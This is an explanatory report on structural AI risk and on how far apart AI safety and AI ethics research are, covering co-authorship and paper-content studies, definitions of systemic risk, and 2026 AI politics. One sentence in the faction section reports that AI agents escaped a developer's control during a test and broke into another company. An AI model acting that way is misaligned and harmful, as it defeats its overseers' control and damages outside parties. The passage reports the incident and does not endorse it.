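# Joint research on structural AI risk across AI safety, AI ethics, complex systems and social science

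## The research communities and the problem they share

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and power, and not only from one faulty system or one malicious user. Examples would be an arms race that no government wanted, or an economy that gradually stopped needing workers. Four groups of researchers can contribute to the study of these risks. AI safety researchers worry mainly about severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. Complex systems scientists study how systems with many interacting parts behave, and social scientists study the markets, states and organisations through which the harm would spread. These groups mostly work apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible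 AI Divides*, sorted about 3,500 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that 95.4% hardly engaged with the other field.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The word "structural" entered the discussion of AI risk largely through two political scientists. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every AI risk as either misuse or accident. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by making a fake video of a politician. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies aimed at one agent, such as deterring the criminal or making the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted a third perspective for cases where changing that agent would do little to reduce the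 risk. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than to look for what triggered it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after a first strike. Suppose AI makes it much easier to process surveillance data, and one state learns to track its rival's submarines and missile launchers. The rival now has reason to fear losing its weapons and, in a crisis, to fire them early, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of war even though no AI system malfunctioned, was misused or took part in the fighting. They left open how plausible this scenario is, but compared it to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still dispute how much that mattered.

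Structure can also cause what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. So one crash can belong to more than one of the three categories. The distinction is still useful because it leads people to ask about incentives, which an engineer investigating a crash might otherwise not do.

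Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that AI policy needed social scientists and historians, many of whom spend their careers studying how segregation or war can arise without anyone intending it. They also complained that social scientists, with exceptions mainly in economics, had been slow to take an interest in AI.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) carried structural reasoning to its most extreme conclusion, the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. People lose their wages, and with them the spending power that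 makes firms care what they want. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as "rentier states" that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to theirs. An automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Each weakness then aggravates the others, because firms enriched by automation can buy political influence, and a state that hands out AI wealth to people without jobs gains economic leverage over them. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

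This argument rests on competition, since firms and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. It does not require an AI system that deceives anyone or seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions, the central technical aim of AI safety, would not be enough.

Computer scientists could not test the argument by themselves either. It relies on a claim from political science, that states became more responsive because they needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and on an observation from economics, that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Experiments on language models cannot settle whether voters would keep their influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes. If the claim from political science is wrong, the argument is weaker, however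 capable AI systems become.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint from the perspective of philosophy and sociology. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and in a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Jedlička finds only feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests otherwise, since people have organised against technologies, others have organised to defend them, and countries have adopted them at different speeds. Jedlička also thinks that the expected arrival of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing.

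The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protest and regulation, and argue that AI would weaken all three. But they argue this mostly from incentives and give little evidence about how resistance to earlier technologies went, although historians and sociologists have a great deal of it.

### Four communities

The phrase "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. The present community formed around a different question, which Kaste describes in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. If people built something smarter than themselves, how would they keep it on their side? The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, is one of the older organisations working on this, and a cluster of others has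 formed near it. Much of the research now happens inside the AI companies. Researchers usually gather technical evidence by attacking models to see how they fail, studying the behaviour of systems trained by reward, and taking networks apart to find out what the components do. The community also has a tradition of reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to their field, and they often circulate work as preprints and blog posts. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, conducted because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. This makes the community hard for outsiders to enter, since a sociologist who reads its published papers will still miss part of the argument.

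AI ethics is organized more like a conventional academic field. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018, and the field also has research institutes such as AI Now in New York. Ethics researchers typically ask whom a given system harms and who is accountable. They audit systems for bias, calculate how much accuracy is lost in making a system fairer, write documentation standards for datasets and models, and involve affected people in the research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that this last practice was almost absent from AI safety, while only safety researchers tried to imagine the world after machines match human abilities in general. The two fields share several problems, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance. Research on structural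 risk combines their approaches by studying institutions, as ethics researchers do, over the long time horizons that safety researchers are used to.

Complex systems science is older than AI safety or AI ethics and grew out of physics, biology and economics rather than AI. Its best-known centre, the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, opened in 1984. Researchers in the field study how the behaviour of a whole (a market, an epidemic, an ecosystem) emerges from interactions among its parts, and when a small push tips it into a different state. They use simulations, network data and mathematical models tested against the behaviour of real systems. They routinely study the kinds of feedback loops and cascading failures that appear in structural accounts of AI, but few of them seem to work on AI itself. The field does have some presence in this work through Kulveit, who belongs to the Alignment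 of Complex Systems (ACS) group at Charles University in Prague, and Gyevnár, who belongs to the Institute for Complex Social Dynamics at Carnegie Mellon University.

The social sciences are several communities, so anyone who wants to involve a social scientist has to decide which kind. Economists ask what happens to wages and who owns the machines. Political scientists ask what makes rulers accountable to the people they govern. Sociologists and historians of technology study how people adopt inventions, resist them and turn them to other uses. Many of them distrust technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor for the alternative, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. These fields also use different evidence, from national statistics and comparisons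 between countries to archives, interviews and long-term observation. Most of these scholars work in ordinary university departments, where AI is one topic among many.

### How safety and ethics fell out

The dispute began before ChatGPT. Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers had reacted badly to the sudden fame of superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who thought the topic was at worst a distraction from existing problems. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) named the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them.

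Later papers also tried to reconcile the two sides. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the separation a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems would shape how society handled later ones, and that people working on today's problems could use futurists' forecasting. *Bridging the gap* proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from law in which parties agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it.

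Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves did damage, because "near-term" and "long-term" ran together four separate questions:

- how advanced the AI system is;
- how far in the future its effects lie;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they would be.

People who confuse these can end up disputing a claim their opponent never made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. The labels also obscured the lasting effects of present-day systems, such as unfair automated decisions that entrench inequality for generations. Much structural risk is of this kind.

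Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that clearer terms would help the camps understand each other, but the events of 2023 make that look optimistic. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Elon Musk signed it, and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) set it beside an article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that averting the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of "stochastic parrots", a name for language models that string words together without understanding them. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter's reasoning within days. They wrote that the harms of AI were already here and came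 from companies' choices: exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They asked for rules requiring companies to be open about their systems.

Both documents asked governments to restrain AI developers. The two sides understood each other's terms but disagreed about whether the danger lay in AI itself or in its owners. Later that year, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a further statement on the risk of extinction, which gave those who already suspected the companies of using warnings of doom as advertising little reason to change their minds. In September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described public debate on AI as a set of battles among "deeply divided factions", some of them motivated by revenue or national security. *Views on AI Aren't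 Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) instead described safety and ethics as overlapping communities and the opposition between them as false.

### The factions in late 2026

A series of alarming incidents and heavy election spending have since changed who sides with whom. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) took such reports as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation (*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). On the same day, Lennard (2026) gave nearly the opposite advice in *The Intercept* (*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). Gebru's position has not changed. In an October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*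 (2026), Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and said that the real event was "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry was steering its own regulators. The disagreement of 2023 therefore continues, but it now also divides writers with similar politics.

In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six groups in American AI politics: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The industry is split between groups. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that backs candidates who favour binding rules for the leading AI companies, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the network that opposes such candidates. On data centres, left-wing and right-wing populists joined in opposing the Tech Right, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. The ethics community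 spent nothing on the election, though Gage credits it with influence.

For research on structural risk, the AI Populists are the most interesting newcomers. In Gage's account, they define themselves by asking who has power, while other factions do so by their view of what AI is. The Populists have begun to appeal directly to safety researchers. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), written by an adviser to the populist group Guardrails Alliance, was posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety community talks. It describes the fight for AI safety as a campaign to check corporate power and warns readers not to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally. Two weeks later, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argued on the same forum that funding partisan groups on both the left and the right would probably not turn the other side against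 the cause.

Every candidate whom the populist groups targeted in the general election lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the result is weak evidence of how persuasive the message is. A campaign can unite people who fear extinction with people who fear for their jobs because both want the same bill to pass, but a common opponent doesn't give them a common research programme. Researchers who study corporate power together still have to agree on what they are measuring, and after 2026 they will have to do so on a subject that campaign donors have taken up.

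## How far apart AI safety and AI ethics are, and how to measure it

Two fields can be close in one respect and far apart in another, as the dispute over the pause letter showed. Anyone who funds or takes part in joint work should therefore decide in which respect it is meant to bring the fields closer. Fields can converge at four levels, and convergence at each level needs its own evidence.

| Level | What would show convergence | What is easily mistaken for it |
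|---|---|---|
| Topic | Both fields publish research on the same risk, such as mass unemployment | Papers that mention the other field's worries in the introduction and then drop them |
| Terms | Researchers from both fields apply a word to the same cases | One word with two meanings |
| Methods | Each field accepts results obtained with the other's methods | Borrowing a technique without the question it was built to answer |
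| Remedies | Both fields back the same law, standard or safeguard | Separate demands that happen to target the same company |

Two pairs of researchers have tried to measure the divide on a large scale. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers contain. Co-authorship shows who has had the chance to learn from whom, but it isn't evidence of convergence at any of the four levels, since people can write a paper together and still disagree about most things.

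### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller, who published through an association set up to bring safety and ethics together, started with 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the others were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that were not about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

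Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They then dropped everyone with a single paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written together.

Homophily, the share of collaborations that linked people of the same group, was 83.1%. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps, where each step leads from an author to a co-author. Randomly reassigning the group labels 1,000 times, while keeping the network unchanged, gave 21.5% as the figure expected by chance.

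The shortfall is real but modest, and it does not mean that each field is close-knit. By the same measure, 23.6% of safety pairs are connected within five steps, but only 15.0% of ethics pairs are. A random pair of ethics researchers is therefore less likely to be connected this closely than a random pair with one researcher from each field.

### A network of six authors

Homophily can be computed as the share of co-authorship links that stay within a field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety, and Dan, Eva and Finn work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three links. Eva has written with Dan and with Finn, which makes two more. Cleo and Dan have also written a paper together. Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%.

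Whether 83% is high depends on the sizes of the groups. Six people form 15 possible pairs, of which 6 are within a field, so random collaboration would give 40%. If five of the six people worked on safety, it would give 67%, and 83% would be much less notable. This is why Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, call the plain percentage unreliable for comparing networks with different make-ups. Comparing how likely pairs are to be linked within and across fields is safer. Here, 5 of the 6 same-field pairs have written together, but only 1 of the 9 cross-field pairs has.

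Roytburg and Miller labelled 1,233 of their 4,564 authors pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics. Random pairing among authors in those two groups would give a homophily of about 51%, so the headline figure of 83.1% is well above chance. That comparison leaves out the other 2,328 authors, 51% of the total, who were labelled mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they handled the mixed authors when calculating the headline figure, but it is possible to work it out.

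Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', stay within their own field. So for every collaboration between the fields, there are about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, which means 4.91 out of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a field. The figures match without a separate category for collaborations with mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller almost certainly left those authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side.

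Suppose Cleo has also published on fairness and counts as mixed. If she is left out, the three remaining links are all within a field, so homophily is 100%. If she is kept as a group of her own, only three of the six links join people with the same label, so homophily is 50%. Homophily among the same six people can therefore be 50%, 83% or 100%, depending on how Cleo is treated.

"Mixed" is a loose label, because one ethics keyword in one safety paper is enough for an author to get it, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. The language model only decided which papers to keep, so the labels still depend on keywords. In a trial on papers sorted by hand, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The true share of established authors who work on both subjects is probably well below 51%. But 83.1% probably overstates how separate the fields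 are, because that figure either leaves out the people most likely to connect them or counts them on one side.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors connecting almost everyone in the network, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, but this also happened in the shuffled networks.

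The same pattern appears within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, by doctoral students in social science, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds that a small set of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together. A funder who backed the best-connected people in AI might be backing people with no particular interest in the other field.

### What the papers contain

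Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took a different approach in the October 2026 version of their study, using a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score 3,555 papers. About half are the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES, and the rest are a collection of safety papers that includes preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on "engagement", which is how directly it deals with the other field's positions, and on "integration", which is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high on each scale gives four modes of engagement.

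| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. For example, a paper on mislabelled training data counts as disengaged even though its subject gives no reason to mention AI ethics. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Specialists in most subjects ignore most of the work in neighbouring fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not score any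 other pair of fields in the same way, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational toward the other field, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than many do. Safety papers more often place ethical concerns next to their own without discussing what ethics researchers think. This contrast may be partly because ethics conferences accept critical essays, whereas safety researchers have blogs and forums for their polemics, which the dataset excludes.

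To check the language model's grading, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh graded 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes and 100 random ones from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

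Classification errors could change the small counts substantially, but they would barely affect the main finding that most papers are disengaged. If the model misjudged just 2% of the disengaged papers, 67 more would belong in the other modes, which is more than all 59 bridging papers. Disengagement would still stand at about 93%. We can safely conclude that bridging is rare, but a rise from 59 papers to 80 in a later count could easily be noise.

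Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sort the contents of the 163 papers not classed as disengaged into 15 themes. The rarest was collective safety, or whether AI systems that are each safe on their own are still safe in large numbers. Only six papers joined the two fields on this theme. Such systems might collude, fail to coordinate, or all break at once because they share a component. Of the 15 themes, collective safety is the closest to structural risk, since the harm can arise while every system behaves as its designers intended. Competition that pushes developers to neglect safety, which is also a structural theme, appeared in about one paper in seven.

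Each field already has relevant work. When one of the two researchers labelled the whole dataset by risk, "accumulative systemic risks", a category from the safety list, came up 114 times. Corporate capture of regulation, from the ethics list, came up 75 times, though job losses and wage polarisation came up only 15 times. A project on structural risk could therefore build on this work, but it would have to introduce the people behind these papers to each other.

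### Closest on remedies, furthest on methods

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of AI safety and AI ethics papers year by year and found the two fields growing more similar in topic, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. They warn that part of the trend may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.

Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence that the two fields are close, because they can use the same or similar terms differently. Ethics researchers who want AI to be explainable usually want the people it affects, such as someone refused a loan, to be given a reason. Safety researchers who work on interpretability want to know what a network is computing so that they can monitor or control it. Bristow and colleagues point out that safety researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, whereas ethics researchers may also use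 it to mean a threat to the existence of a particular community.

AI safety and AI ethics are furthest apart in their methods. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, the two fields overlap mostly on questions of values, such as whose preferences a model should learn. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, which 20% of disengaged papers address. Papers that engage with the other field also tend to cite discrimination as a harm without contributing a method for reducing it.

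In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Nearly all saw value in research on human subjects, but those with technical backgrounds valued it less and collaborated less across disciplines. Most respondents came from a conference meant to unite the fields, so the gap among researchers in general may well be wider.

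The two sides agree on remedies more than their public quarrel suggests. Bristow and colleagues list several open letters supported by both sides, including a request for legal protection for outsiders who test AI models. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 163 papers, the model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies and marked only 1.4% of them as opposed. Nobody independently checked the model's coding, and 1.4% looks low for a set that includes 32 confrontational papers.

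### The case for staying apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging AI safety and AI ethics, but only on shared problems. They do not ask the two communities to merge or reconcile their philosophies, and they accept that keeping some distance has advantages.

Diversity is one good argument against merging AI safety and AI ethics. Groups that work separately tend to make different mistakes, and if everyone adopted a single framework that turned out to be wrong, nobody would be left outside it to notice. But independent work corrects errors only if somebody compares the results, and researchers who never cite the other field are not doing that.

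A joint statement can also create false consensus by hiding a conflict about values that returns as soon as there is money to divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard some of these conflicts as legitimate and want a vocabulary that separates them from disputes about facts. Keeping the fields apart can cause a similar problem, though. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (2017) reports that when people associate mainly with their own group, minorities overestimate their share of the population and majorities underestimate the minority's. Researchers who talk mostly to others in their field can likewise come to believe that their views are more common than they are.

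Confrontation can also be useful, because people who attack a field's premises raise questions that a polite joint project would avoid, such as who pays for the research and whose evidence counts. When the stochastic parrots researchers rejected the pause letter, they listed concentrated power among AI's harms. A mediator looking for common ground in March 2023 might have asked them to leave that out, but it has since become one of the most likely subjects for joint work.

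Some researchers object to bridging on principle, because they deny that both sides have something to offer. Bristow and colleagues believe these critics are a minority, but give no count. Others would cooperate on conditions; some ethics researchers, for example, want safety researchers to first acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. The dispute is evidently heated, since Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked none of their commenters by name.

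These objections apply more to uniting the fields than to joint work on one problem, and the case for joint work on structural risk is fairly strong. For example, a safety researcher might model an economy run by AI agents and assume that regulators act independently of the companies they regulate. An ethics researcher who has studied regulatory capture can tell whether that assumption is plausible and so help improve the model, even if the two still disagree about extinction.

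### Whether there are two sides at all

Bristow and colleagues go further and argue that describing the field as two camps is itself harmful. Political scientists have found that conflict is more likely to escalate when people sort themselves into exclusive groups, because fewer people then hold the mixed views that help the groups understand each other. On many questions about AI, a person's camp is a poor guide to their views. Researchers within each camp disagree about whether powerful AI is close, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether open models are dangerous. Bristow and colleagues do think that one difference is fundamental. Safety researchers generally expect that AI nobody can control will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disputes about urgency and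 money.

Other papers divide the field differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes at least three groups by the futures they imagine and by how much power they think people have to change course. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) finds two extremes within the ethics debate alone, one that expects better technology to fix society's faults and one that stresses the unacceptable risks of AI.

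This is a problem for the measurements, because both studies sorted papers into safety and ethics before measuring the distance between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh adopted the binary to keep their dataset manageable. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", a recent attempt to bring social science into safety research, because they found it unclear what the term covers, although it is one of the first places to look for work that bridges the two fields. Still, the two categories describe conferences and collaborations reasonably well, though they describe individual researchers rather badly. Authors labelled as purely safety or purely ethics collaborate within their field far more than chance would predict, but many people work somewhere in between.

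### What the two studies leave out

Neither study measures the divide between people who study AI and people who study societies, which matters most for structural risk. Social scientists and complex systems scientists appear in the data only if they publish at AI conferences or with safety laboratories. Roytburg and Miller left out journals and preprints, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints but left out forums such as LessWrong. If an economist and a safety researcher published a joint paper on automation and tax revenue in an economics journal, it would appear in neither dataset.

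Neither pair of researchers set out to count work on structural risk specifically. Anyone measuring whether joint research on it is growing would have to start from a problem, such as what happens to democratic accountability when governments no longer depend on taxing wages. They would gather everything written about that problem in economics and political science journals, at AI conferences and on safety forums, and label authors by training and department instead of by keyword. They could then count the mixed teams each year and, as Roytburg and Miller did, compare the result with shuffled labels. Two readers from different fields would still have to read those teams' papers and independently judge whether each one combines two fields' methods or only their vocabularies.

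## Agreeing on what structural, systemic and sociotechnical harm mean

To judge whether a paper combines the methods of two fields or only their vocabularies, readers need to know what each field means by its terms. "Structural", "systemic" and "sociotechnical" cause most of the confusion. Each has more than one definition, and people often use them interchangeably because all three refer to something larger than one faulty system.

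Even "risk" is ambiguous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In the last sense, if a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation. An engineer who asks a colleague for "the risk" may want this number, while a sociologist may want the cause, so the same answer won't be useful to both.

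### Structural injustice and structural risk

When political philosophers use the term "structural", they usually draw on the work of Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argued that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, whether or not they share a government. Most philosophers had held that only people living under a common constitution have such obligations to each other. In the global clothing trade, for example, a shopper who buys a cheap shirt breaks no rule, but the choices of many shoppers, retailers and subcontractors together help to keep garment workers in sweatshops.

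Young calls such a pattern a structural injustice. People mostly act blamelessly within accepted rules, but the combined result systematically holds some group back. A court looking for fault would miss most of the participants, so Young added a "social connection model" of responsibility, in which everyone who takes part in the process shares a duty to help change it, for example by organising, voting or protesting. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, agrees that structural harm comes from countless apparently innocent interactions, but argues that the model is not realistic or socially effective enough. Whether this criticism holds depends partly on how people behave when told they share responsibility, which psychologists could study.

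AI safety researchers generally follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe in using "structural" for danger that comes from incentives and institutions rather than from an accident or misuse. Like Young, they think that correcting a single agent will often change little. But a structural injustice requires victims whom the structure puts at a disadvantage, and who are usually suffering already, while a structural risk can exist when no one is disadvantaged or suffering. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, war could destroy both states, although neither was oppressing the other. Conversely, an economy that keeps its cleaners poor for a century is structurally unjust even if it is stable.

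### Systemic risk in finance and in EU law

Bankers and their regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before AI researchers did. If one bank cannot repay its loans, the banks that lent to it may fail too, and frightened depositors may then withdraw all their money from banks that were sound. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes Kaufman and Scott's standard definition of systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The evidence for this risk is that most or all of the parts move together.

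The legal meaning in the European Union is different. Under point 65 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
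- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Later amendments to Article 3 added definitions of small companies and rewrote the definition of safety components, but did not change the definition of systemic risk. That definition does not require a system to break down. Carey points out that financial systemic risk arises inside the financial system, whereas the legal category also covers harm that a model does to the society around it.

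The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They urged the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models. On that reading of the condition about capabilities, a risk can stop being systemic in law without getting smaller, because newer models have overtaken the one that causes it.

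That chapter belongs to a voluntary code, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives examples, including concentration of power and threats to non-discrimination, economic security and democratic processes. So AI safety researchers worry about most of the risks on the compulsory list, while companies use their own judgement about much of what concerns ethics researchers and social scientists. Chain reactions, the core of the financial meaning, are one of six "contributing characteristics" that may help to identify a systemic risk but are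 not essential to it.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the Act's definition largely ignores how risks cascade through connected systems. They quote the definition without its last condition, about spreading along the value chain, which makes it look worse than it is. Their criticism is still mostly right, because a flaw spreading from a model into a hundred products is different from one product's failure causing the next to fail.

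Academic work uses "systemic" even more broadly. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the Act's definition, noted that it differs from the one used in finance, and reviewed 86 documents chosen from an initial 1,781. They found 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk, ranging from loss of control to discrimination and harm to animals. Because they searched for "structural risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm" as well as "systemic risk", their taxonomy is a useful list of large-scale worries about AI but poor evidence of what people mean by "systemic". They also concluded that systemic risks usually build up gradually, as climate change does. The code's compulsory list, however, includes weapons attacks and cyberattacks, which can happen in a day.

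### Sociotechnical harm

The word "sociotechnical" comes from studies of workplaces. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London published a study of British coal mines where new machinery had disappointed its owners. The machinery had broken up the small teams in which miners shared tasks and looked after one another. Researchers at the institute concluded from this and later studies that managers should design the technology and the organisation of work together.

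*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) brought the idea of sociotechnical systems into research on fair algorithms. It describes five "traps" for computer scientists. One is checking whether an algorithm's outputs are fair while ignoring what people do with them, for instance when a judge follows a risk score for some defendants and overrules it for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) uses "sociotechnical" for almost any harm from an algorithm in use. Its five categories include stereotyping, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some groups and damage to social systems.

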